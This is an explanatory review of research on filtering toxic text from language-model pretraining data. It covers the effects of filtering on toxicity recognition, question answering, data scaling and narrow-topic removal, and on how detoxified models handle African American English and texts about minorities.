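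Books and web pages have the highest concentrations of toxic text in the Pile, which fits the idea that exposure to toxicity helps recognition. They also contain much more dialogue, slang and argument than patents or biomedical papers. A model may need that everyday language, even when it isn't toxic, to tell an insult from a joke. Removing an entire source removes both the toxic text and the everyday language, so these experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

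### The inverse filter

The inverse filter removed the 7.8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, and the resulting model scored higher than the unfiltered one on all four recognition tests. The largest gain was on Social Bias Frames, from 91.2 to 93.2. The model also produced 15.6% more toxic text on average.

The filter slightly raises the proportion of toxic documents without adding any. Text that scored above 0.5 made up 24.2% of the original data and about 26.2% of what remained. It is surprising that such a small shift would produce the best recognition of any toxicity filter in the set.

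The removed pages may instead have been poor training material. Product listings and pages of navigation links are unlikely to get high toxicity scores, and a model learns little from them. The same model also did slightly better on unrelated question-answering tests, which fits this explanation better than one based on toxicity alone.

A developer who wants a model that recognizes toxic text well may not need an inverse filter. The model trained with the strictest quality filter did about as well as the inverse-filtered one. It tied on ToxiGen, was within 0.1 points on two other tests, and scored 0.9 points higher on the fourth round of DynaHate. It also continued fewer of the non-toxic openings with toxic text, 44.7% compared with 49.6%. But the quality filter discards over half of the corpus, which could be a problem for a developer who is short of text.

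### Why fine-tuning does not make up the loss

The models pretrained on filtered data did worse even though every model received labelled examples of the same kind as the test texts. A likely reason is that a label gives only a yes or no. To apply it to new texts, a model has to connect the example with other expressions that people use in the same way, and it learns most of those connections in pretraining.

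A labelled example might use the name of a harmless household object as code for an ethnic group. A model trained on forum threads with several such codes can learn from this example that the whole family of expressions is hateful, while a model that never saw those threads may learn only that one word is suspicious. It will then miss the next code, and it may also flag an advertisement for the object.

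This would explain why the loss is concentrated in DynaHate, whose annotators looked for expressions that a classifier had not yet learned. ToxiGen's training and test statements are both machine-generated, so the labelled examples probably cover more of what appears in the test. This mechanism is plausible, but Longpre and colleagues did not test it directly.

The researchers conclude that later fine-tuning does not easily erase the effects of choices about pretraining data. The experiment supports this for recognition, but it tested only one amount of one kind of fine-tuning. The researchers used the same settings for all the models and did not try to bring the models trained on filtered data up to the baseline's level with more labelled examples or a second round of pretraining on toxic text.

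The experiment is even less informative about post-training that aims to make a model polite. The toxic-generation scores all come from base models, but most people use models that developers have trained further. The 35% reduction from filtering at a threshold of 0.5 might persist, shrink or disappear after supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

### The advice to developers

Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to make a model good at recognizing toxic text and deal with toxic output later. They cite research in which instruction tuning, or controlling the model's word choices as it writes, reduced toxic output. For developers who mainly care about performance on toxic text, they recommend an inverse filter.

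This advice is reasonable for a moderation tool, because its toxic output hardly matters and a missed threat can do real harm. The case is weaker for a general chatbot. The advice assumes that developers can correct a model pretrained on more toxic data at least as well as a filtered one, but the researchers did not apply correction to their own models. If the correction fails for some users or prompts, a developer who used the inverse filter starts from a more toxic base model. In return, the inverse filter improved recognition by an average of 1.4% in a single model.

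### How reliable the results are

The biggest weakness is that the researchers apparently trained only one model for each version of the data. Two models trained on the same data will differ slightly, because random starting values and document order affect the result. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell a small effect of filtering from chance variation.

The paper's results for quality filters provide an indirect check because they include a second set of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ from the first set without explanation. On single tests the difference is as large as 1.9 points, more than many of the losses from mild filtering. The averages differ by only about 0.2% because the individual differences largely cancel out.

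Recalculating the main results against this second baseline barely changes them. The loss is 5.1% instead of 5.2% at a threshold of 0.3, and 1.6% instead of 1.8% at 0.5. The average gain from the inverse filter is 1.5% instead of 1.4%, but its gain on Social Bias Frames shrinks from 2 points to 0.1. The averages are therefore more reliable than the results of any single test.

On both corpora, average recognition fell at every step from the mildest threshold to the strictest. If the threshold had no effect, five scores would appear in that order by chance only once in 120 times, and here it happened twice. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, though the exact size of the drop at 0.3 remains unclear.

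The toxic-generation results have a different problem because Perspective both filtered the data and graded the output. It misses the same kinds of abuse in both. It may also wrongly treat a dialect as toxic, in which case a model that has stopped writing in that dialect will appear to have improved. The recognition tests avoid this problem because their labels do not come from Perspective.

The results may also apply less well to current systems. Both corpora are almost entirely English, and the models were small even by the standards of 2023. The researchers also fine-tuned their models for each recognition test, whereas many developers now prompt a model with a written policy. In an early version of the paper, the researchers predicted that the findings would carry over to prompted models, but they did not test this.

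Other researchers cannot check the original models either. Longpre and colleagues say organizational constraints prevented them from releasing their models or code.

### Later evidence

Later papers often cite the recognition result as established. Stranisci and Hardmeier accurately summarize it as a negative effect of filtering on toxicity classification. Others have overstated it. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that filtering can make it harder to train a model to refuse requests correctly, but Longpre and colleagues did not test refusals.

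A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the full experiment. In the closest study, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the forum 4chan to C4 and found that recognition on ToxiGen rose with the proportion of toxic text. They trained two models for each mixture and kept the amount of C4 constant, so a shortage of ordinary text cannot explain the result. But they added extremely toxic text from one forum, whereas a normal filter removes moderately toxic text from the whole web.

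Rathi and Radford tested whether models can still recognize a type of text that was filtered from their training data, using medical text instead of toxic text. They removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

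Rathi and Radford argue that this result seems to contradict those for toxicity only because the tasks are different. A model without medical training data can spot a medical text because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Most words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, so the model has to learn when they become hostile.

A second probe, which tested whether models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease, supports this explanation. The filter had removed both fields. The filtered models could still identify a text as medical, but were worse at identifying which field it belonged to. Content moderation often needs distinctions at least as fine, such as whether someone is using a slur or reporting that they were the target of one.

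## How filtering affects tasks unrelated to toxicity

Developers who don't need a model to recognize insults might still hesitate to filter if doing so made the model worse at answering ordinary questions. Longpre and colleagues tested this with their models trained on differently filtered versions of C4. Average scores on general question-answering tests fell by up to 2.7% as the filter became stricter. This loss is modest and may have little to do with toxicity.

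### Question answering on C4

The researchers fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a popular question-answering dataset, to teach it the general task. They then tested it on about 30 datasets, most of which it had not trained on. The score is F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris in France", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

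The table shows the percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered C4, with the datasets grouped by the source of their text or the skill they test. Contrast sets are existing questions that people altered by hand to make them harder.

| Type of question | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
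| Web | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Books | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Biomedical | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| Academic | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Common sense | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Contrast sets | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Average | +0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Share of data kept | 98% | 95% | 86% | 76% | 61% |

These are relative changes, so a model with an F1 of 60 would drop to about 58.4 at the strictest threshold. Scores fell most on questions based on Wikipedia and web pages, and hardly changed on academic questions. The inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic 8% of documents, raised the average by 1.7%. Its largest gains were on academic questions (4.9%) and common sense (4.1%).

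Some of these differences are hard to interpret because the categories overlap and one of them, books, contains only a single dataset. Four of the seven web datasets also count as Wikipedia datasets. Three of the four biomedical datasets also count as academic, yet the biomedical score fell by about 3% while the academic score barely changed, so much of the biomedical loss may come from the one remaining dataset, BioASQ.

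### How much could be chance

The researchers trained one model per filter and published these results only for C4, so there is no second corpus to check them against. Their experiments on the Pile, in which they removed one type of source at a time, give some idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

Removing the Pile's "social" sources, such as chat logs, emails and subtitles, took out only about 1% of the data. Yet performance fell by 3.7% on web questions and 3.5% on common-sense questions, and rose by 3.5% on both academic questions and contrast sets. It seems unlikely that removing so little text caused changes this large. All nine models with a source removed also did worse than the full-Pile model on web and common-sense questions, probably in part because the full-Pile model happened to do well on them.

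On C4, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model on Wikipedia questions at every threshold, even the one that removed only 2% of the data. Here too, the unfiltered model may have scored unusually well, which would explain part of the losses. Changes of 3% or 4% in a single category are therefore weak evidence that filtering harms a particular subject.

The averages vary less. Removing social text, Wikipedia, academic papers or code from the Pile changed the average by at most 0.4%. By that standard, the 0.7% loss at a threshold of 0.9 might be chance, but the losses of 2.0% and 2.7% are probably real. The average also fell with each stricter threshold, and a baseline that happened to score unusually high or low could not produce that order.

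### Less data, less variety or the loss of good text

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may come from having less training data overall. They do not report a model trained on C4 with the same share of documents removed at random, which would test this.

A shorter training run cannot be the reason, because all the models trained on about 185 billion tokens. The models with less data repeated more of it, but not much more. Dodge and colleagues counted about 198 billion tokens in C4 without its word list, so the unfiltered model saw most of the corpus about once. At a threshold of 0.3, the model would have seen the remaining text about one and a half times. Toxic documents tend to be long, but even if the filter had left only a third of the tokens, the model would have seen them about three times.

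Repetition on that scale should do little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that returns from repeating data diminish after about four passes. The number of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss.

Loss of variety is a more plausible explanation. If the only page about a small town's history also describes a murder, a filter may remove it, and repeating other pages will not teach the model about the town. Random deletion would have the same effect, though, so this explanation doesn't require toxic text to have any special value. It is also incomplete, because many of the test questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to have seen the fact in training.

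The kind of text removed matters. Books make up 7% of the Pile, and removing them lowered the average by 2.7%. The strictest toxicity filter lowered it by the same amount on C4, but removed 39% of the data. Code and mathematics make up 19% of the Pile, yet removing them lowered the average by only 0.1%. The largest loss, 4.8%, came from removing the Common Crawl pages, which cover a very wide range of subjects. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a mix of varied, well-written sources matters more than the amount of data.

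Their quality filters provide a comparison within C4 itself. The strictest one kept only 46% of the data, less than any of the toxicity filters, and the average still rose by 0.7%. A milder one that kept 91% raised it by 2.5%. Three filters that kept about three-quarters of the corpus had very different effects:

| Filter | Data kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality filter, threshold 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% |
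| Toxicity filter, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Inverse quality filter, which removes the highest-scoring documents | 73% | −3.1% |

This is only partial evidence against the data-quantity explanation. A quality filter could help a model by removing bad pages while hurting it slightly less by leaving less text. The gain did shrink as the filter became stricter, but this could be because less text remained or because a stricter filter also deletes better pages. The comparison shows that removing a quarter of a corpus doesn't have to make a model worse, but it doesn't show what removing a random quarter would do.

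The toxicity filter may lower scores partly because it removes some of the same text as the inverse quality filter, since the more toxic documents in C4 tend to score higher for quality. Scores fell most in the same three categories under the inverse quality filter and the toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.3. The inverse quality filter lowered scores by 6.4% on contrast sets, 5.0% on Wikipedia questions and 4.5% on web questions. If the researchers compared both filtered models with the same unfiltered model, chance variation in that model could explain some of the similarity.

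The loss of long, well-written documents is therefore the most plausible of the three explanations, but the quality score doesn't reliably predict the results. Books have some of the highest quality scores, yet every quality filter lowered performance on the one books dataset, by as much as 6.7%. Biomedical and academic text has low quality scores, but performance on questions about those subjects rose by more than 6% with the mildest quality filter.

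### When compute is plentiful and text is scarce

Longpre and colleagues had about as much text as their models could use in one pass. A developer with far more computing power may have to go through the same text many times, and each deleted document then matters more. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether such a developer should filter at all. They defined the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model can reach with it, however much compute that takes:

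L*(D) = min over M and N of the loss after training on D with M parameters for N steps.

Researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023 and applied five common filters to it. One kept only English pages (28% of the tokens), one removed highly repetitive pages (leaving 45%), and one kept pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" (50%). The other two were complete cleaning procedures, RefinedWeb, which kept 13%, and DCLM-Baseline, which kept 2.1%. The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time and measured their loss on C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of synthetic texts.

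With 15 million parameters, the model trained on raw Common Crawl kept a higher loss than the models trained on four of the five filtered versions. With 330 million or more, its loss fell below that of all five after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the raw text. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

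Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text because 2.1% of such a small sample is only about 14 million tokens, which may be too few for any model. The raw sample still gave better results.

The researchers also added junk, including new web pages with the words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, except at the largest amount, which was eight times the size of the original sample. Even then, the researchers expected the model to catch up with more training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

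A simple mathematical model offers a possible reason. Suppose the data come from several tasks with completely separate inputs, and a linear model of rank r has to learn them all. Its lowest possible error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + … + σ²(ρ),

where each σ measures the importance of one independent pattern in the data and ρ is the number of patterns. A small model has to leave some patterns out, and junk can crowd out useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the error is zero and the junk does no harm. Toxic text fits the assumption of separate inputs poorly, because it shares most of its vocabulary with harmless text. Shuffled pages share their vocabulary with ordinary pages too, however, and the larger models coped with those.

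With a billion parameters, models needed more passes through larger samples before raw text overtook RefinedWeb: about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that raw text would do better than filtered text at about 10^30 calculations. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26, around 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The projection could be far off because it extends results from at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger.

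The study therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Longpre and colleagues got from quality filters. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for only about one pass over a large corpus. At that scale, training on well-filtered text should still work better than training on raw text.

None of the five filters targeted toxicity, and the researchers did not measure toxic generation or recognition of toxic text. A model can have a low loss on educational pages and still write insults. But if large models can benefit from shuffled words, they can probably also learn something from a heated forum thread or a violent novel. Hateful pages that make false claims might be an exception, since Mohri and colleagues expect text with wrong facts to do lasting damage. They found little such text in a brief check of four academic subjects, but did not look at claims about groups of people.

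The experiments also tested only dense transformers, a standard type of network, that had no post-training. Small samples contain fewer duplicate pages than all of Common Crawl, and pages from before 2023 contain little AI-generated text.

### Removing one narrow subject

Some developers filter out a specific kind of knowledge instead of a style of language. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered data. Their strict filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a technical word list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage.

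The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities on three tests of common sense and reading, or on the 53 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that have little to do with the removed text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Anthropic. Removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons preserved useful capabilities and reduced accuracy on a test of harmful ones by 33% relative to the random baseline. Rathi and Radford made the removal narrower by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents.

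Removing text about a narrow topic, such as engineered viruses, should do less general harm than filtering out toxic text, because the deleted text is concentrated in a few fields. The model can still learn law, cooking and football from the rest of the web. People use toxic language about every subject, so a broad toxicity filter removes text about all of them. It also removes arguments, jokes and fiction that may help a model with language in general.

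The biology experiment is weaker evidence for this contrast than it first appears. Its filter removed a larger share of documents than Perspective removed from C4 at a threshold of 0.9, but a smaller share than at 0.7. At those two thresholds, the average loss was only 0.7% to 1.2%, which could easily go unnoticed on a handful of benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

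### The general cost for a developer

The effect of filtering depends mainly on the threshold. At 0.9 or 0.95, the measured change in question answering is too small to tell apart from chance. At 0.5 or 0.3, a loss of about 2% to 3% is likely for a model of this size trained on C4. Nobody has shown that the same figure holds for larger models, or for tasks such as writing and programming.

Deleting these documents probably caused the loss, but it is much less certain that their toxicity was the reason. Deleting the same amount of text at random might have caused nearly as large a loss, and so might deleting equally long and well-written documents that contained no abuse. If the loss comes from removing good prose, a developer could avoid some of the loss by cutting only the abusive passages from long documents, or by adding clean text of similar quality. Neither remedy would fully work if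 the toxic language itself is useful.

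## How detoxified models handle minority dialects and texts about minorities

A model can get much worse at one group's language while its average scores barely change. The filters' bias against African American English and mentions of minorities makes this likely, and two teams measured it in 2021. Both found that making a model less toxic worsened its predictions of text by or about minorities more than its predictions of other text.

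### Measuring coverage

To measure what a group loses, researchers compute a model's loss on its text before and after detoxification, which here means any step that makes the model write less toxic text. They do the same for a comparison group, then calculate how much more the loss rose for the first group:

extra loss = (loss after − loss before, group A) − (loss after − loss before, group B).

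A positive number means that the gap has widened. Subtracting the earlier loss is necessary because the groups rarely start with the same loss, and comparing only detoxified models would attribute to detoxification a gap that already existed.

Perplexity can make the gap between two groups look wider even when the gap in loss hasn't changed. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same increase in loss multiplies every perplexity by the same factor. If the loss rises by 0.5 for both groups, a perplexity of 60 becomes 99 and a perplexity of 200 becomes 330. It is therefore safer to compare the factors by which perplexity rose, which are both about 1.65 in this example.

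### Models trained on filtered data

At DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested pretraining filters directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and others on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. Even the 0.2 cut-off is stricter than the strictest one Longpre and colleagues used, 0.3, though Perspective's scores may have shifted between the two experiments.

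The team also tried two methods that don't change the training data. In output filtering, the model writes several continuations and a separate classifier picks the least toxic. The other method, PPLM ("plug and play language models"), is a form of steering. Combining all three methods cut the share of toxic prompts that led to toxic text to a sixth of the best previously published result, and the share of non-toxic prompts that did so to a seventeenth.

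The table shows the loss of each model on clean web pages, toxic web pages and Wikipedia articles, with a smaller unfiltered model for comparison.

| Model | Pages scoring below 0.1 | Pages scoring 0.5 or more | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.4 billion parameters | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
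| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The two milder filters barely changed the loss on clean pages but made toxic pages much harder to predict. The strictest filter raised the loss on clean pages too, and overall it left the model about as good as an unfiltered one a third of its size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. This is a relative drop of 30%, compared with the 2.7% that Longpre and colleagues measured on question answering at a threshold of 0.3.

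The strictest filter also weakened the model's recognition of toxicity, lowering the F1 of a classifier built on its activations by 0.05 points, to 0.73. This agrees with the later results of Longpre and colleagues. Human raters, however, noticed little change in the writing. Welbl and colleagues found differences of at most 4% in how often raters judged it comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt.

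### Which groups lost most

The researchers tested coverage of texts about people using Wikipedia sentences from BOLD, a bias dataset. The comparison of actors is the cleanest because the unfiltered model's loss was almost identical for sentences about male actors (3.412) and actresses (3.414). Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss for actresses more at every threshold. This may be partly because a filter that deletes pornography also deletes many mentions of actresses.

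Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. The sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss under the unfiltered model, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, so the largest increase was not in the text that was already hardest to predict.

Welbl and colleagues compared losses on tweets in African American English and White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53 versus 4.77), probably because the dialect is so rare in C4. Filtering widened this gap, and stronger filters widened it more. Perspective was also more likely to label the African American English tweets toxic, which suggests that the filter had removed a disproportionate amount of similar text from the training data. The paper's charts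 show the order of the increases for all these groups more clearly than their exact sizes.

### When human raters disagreed with Perspective

The same team checked the automatic scores against human judgment. They prepared 300 continuations for each setting, including extra ones with high Perspective scores, and weighted the results to correct for this. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sarcasm, news-style accounts of violence and quotations of toxic text caused many of the disagreements.

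On average, the raters confirmed that detoxification works, because methods that lowered the Perspective score also lowered the human score. This supports the experiments of Longpre and colleagues, who graded output with Perspective alone. But the two scores diverged when Welbl and colleagues looked only at continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. As detoxification became stronger, Perspective's average score for these texts stayed at about 0.85 while the average human score fell almost to zero, which means that most of the text Perspective still flagged was harmless.

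As with pretraining filters, this is partly because toxic text is rare. Once detoxification has removed most toxic text from a model's output, false positives make up most of what a classifier flags, even if the classifier is no worse than before.

The errors were also unevenly distributed. Of the most strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% mentioned the word "gay". Tightening the filter further to lower the remaining scores would mostly teach the model to avoid such words.

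Automatic scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. Welbl and colleagues prompted the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one with tweets:

| Measure | African American English, unfiltered | African American English, filtered | White-aligned English, unfiltered | White-aligned English, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, according to Perspective | 72% | 22% | 59% | 14% |
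| Average human toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective, prompts in African American English led to more toxic text both before and after filtering. The human scores show no such pattern, but with only 100 samples per setting and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, they cannot rule out a modest difference in either direction.

The raters had no special guidance on dialect, and the researchers acknowledge that some raters may not have known that African Americans reclaim certain slurs. The researchers still considered it unsafe for a model to write those slurs, because a model has no identity of its own.

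### Detoxifying a model after pretraining

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify a model without changing its pretraining data. They started from GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, and used online comments with toxicity labels from Jigsaw.

The simplest method, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains the model further on comments labeled non-toxic, in the hope that it will forget toxic language. Two others guide the model as it writes. One is PPLM. The other, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model to judge each possible next token, and changes the token's probability roughly as follows:

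new probability ∝ GPT-2's probability × (probability that the text is non-toxic)^ω.

The weight ω sets how strongly the second model affects token probabilities. If that model gives a token a 50% chance of being harmless, a weight of 0.3 multiplies the token's probability by about 0.8, before rescaling. GeDi's default weight of 30 multiplies it by about one billionth. The fourth method is output filtering, which selects from ten continuations.

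Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on pairs of equivalent tweets, one in African American English and the other in White-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The table gives the perplexities, with the factor of increase over GPT-2 in brackets. It omits output filtering, which doesn't change the model's probabilities.

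| Method | Toxic, White-aligned | Non-toxic, White-aligned | Non-toxic, African American English | Non-toxic, identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 70 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| DAPT | 222 (×3.2) | 156 (×2.5) | 540 (×2.8) | 425 (×3.3) |
| PPLM | 160 (×2.3) | 133 (×2.1) | 425 (×2.2) | 555 (×4.3) |
| GeDi, weight 0.3 | 202 (×2.9) | 95 (×1.5) | 328 (×1.7) | 384 (×3.0) |

Every method raised perplexity on harmless tweets about minorities by at least as large a factor as on toxic tweets. With PPLM, the increase for harmless tweets was nearly twice as large.

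The evidence that detoxification hurts African American English disproportionately is weaker than it first looks. Perplexity rose from 193 to 540 on African American English and from 62 to 156 on the comparison dialect. The researchers call the first increase disproportionately large, but the factors are close, at 2.8 and 2.5. Converted to loss, the gap between the dialects widened by only 0.03 to 0.11 per token, depending on the method.

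The perplexity gap between African American English and White-aligned English widened far more when the researchers increased GeDi's weight. Without GeDi, perplexity was 3.1 times as high for African American English. As the weight rose from 0 to about 5, the ratio rose to 3.9, then 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. The researchers did not use the default weight of 30 for the perplexity tests because it made perplexities nearly infinite.

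Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' writing with GPT-2's. Each model continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three people judged each pair of continuations. They rated the text from all four methods less toxic than GPT-2's, but more than 80% of them considered GeDi's text less relevant to the topic, and they rated the text from every method except DAPT less fluent.

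The detoxified models' text was consistently worse for African American English prompts. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for its relevance half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones. Given the African American English version of a prompt about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued with a broken phrase about an unlimited number of visitors, and DAPT with a remark about wearing a dress in one's sixties.

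None of the four methods removes anything from the pretraining data, so correcting a model after pretraining can also reduce its coverage. Xu and colleagues expect this loss to force speakers of African American English to switch to another dialect to get good results. They also point to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### The proposed cause

Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets, whose labels link African American English and words for minorities with toxicity even where the text is harmless. The same bias leads pretraining filters to delete harmless text.

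Each method passes these errors on to the model differently. The non-toxic comments used for DAPT contain too little of the dialect and too few identity words, so the model loses both along with the insults. In PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, a classifier or second model trained on the same labels steers the text away from the dialect and identity words. A pretraining filter with a biased classifier deletes the documents from which the model would have learned them. Detoxifying at a later stage therefore does not help if the labels stay the same.

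This explanation fits the identity mentions well but is less certain for dialect. The researchers trained their methods on comments and tested them on tweets, and they accept that this mismatch explains some of the lost quality. A dialect that is rare in online comments would probably suffer more from the mismatch, even if every label were correct. Testing a model trained further on a random mix of toxic and non-toxic comments would help separate the effect of wrong labels from that of the mismatch.

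The experiment by Welbl and colleagues avoids that problem because all their models learned from web pages. But a strict filter also leaves less text of every kind, and a model trained on less data may lose rare language first. That could explain part of the result for African American English. It is a poor explanation for the result on Hispanic American sentences, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

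### Which method costs least

The two papers do not compare all the methods on one scale, and the measures they share can conflict. In the perplexity tests, GeDi raised perplexity the least on harmless tweets in both dialects, but it was run at a hundredth of its default strength. The crowdworkers apparently saw text written at the default strength, and they disliked it. DAPT raised perplexity the most for both dialects but was the only method that did not make the writing less fluent.

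Output filtering looks cheap and fair by comparison. When Welbl and colleagues kept the best of several samples, loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 across all the groups in BOLD. But they also proved that loss is a poor test of this method. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered system still produces each text at least ε times as often as before. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can then rise by no more than

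−(1/n) × ln ε.

If a filter rejected 99% of the texts that mention actresses, the system would almost never write about actresses, but the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046 per token. A small loss gap therefore doesn't rule out bias, though a large one is good evidence of it. Output filtering also fails when the model generates no acceptable text. This often happened in Xu and colleagues' experiment because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt.

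Judged by loss alone, the best trade-off in either paper comes from a pretraining filter that isn't too strict. Compared with no filter, a threshold of 0.1 raised the loss by 0.66 on toxic pages and by only 0.02 on clean ones. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 raised the loss by a further 0.24 on toxic pages and 0.15 on clean ones. But a high loss on toxic pages does not guarantee that a model writes less abuse, and even the milder filters widened the gaps between groups.

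### Do newer models have the same problem?

GPT-2 and DeepMind's test models are tiny by current standards, and neither had the post-training that chatbots now receive. More recent research shows that dialect gaps persist, but not that toxicity filters cause them, because nobody appears to have repeated Welbl and colleagues' comparison with a current model.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families on reasoning problems written in standard American English and African American English. The problems covered mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, with about 300 per condition. Models of every family and size did worse on the African American English versions.

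The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may contribute to the accuracy gap because it tends to break dialect spellings such as "buildin" into more pieces. Elle bypassed it by feeding nine models the problems one character at a time. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five. The models' next-token predictions were also less certain for the African American English version in 93% of the pairs. Most of the gap must therefore come from what the models learned in training.

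Elle found a sign of this in nine base models by calculating how training on a given document would change a model's parameters. The changes from two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, were less similar than those from two unrelated documents in standard English. A model may therefore learn less than expected about a text in one dialect from the same content in the other. Dialect text lost from a corpus would then be harder to replace, but Elle did not compare filtered and unfiltered data.

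The most direct evidence on filters links a model's trouble with queer slang to quality filtering rather than toxicity filtering. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, compares the scores that Dolma's filters give to sentences containing each slang term with how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicts that term. The model was significantly worse at predicting terms from sentences with low quality scores, but its performance had no significant correlation with the toxicity scores.

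The paper therefore suggests that quality filters may have removed the slang. Deas and colleagues found that such filters also tend to discard African American English. But a correlation between low quality scores and difficulty of prediction can't show that filtering is the cause, because unusual spelling and grammar may both lower a sentence's score and make it hard to predict, whether or not a filter removed similar sentences.

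Post-training can also widen the gaps. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested how well models work out what speakers in a dialogue mean. Supervised fine-tuning of the model Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. However, the base model was only about 8% accurate on all three, too low for any earlier gap to show, so fine-tuning may have exposed differences that came from pretraining.

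Preference training often relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American English and steered conversations toward White-aligned English. Elle found a less consistent pattern. Reward models scored single words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English, but they penalized the dialect in some complete answers, depending on the task and the model.

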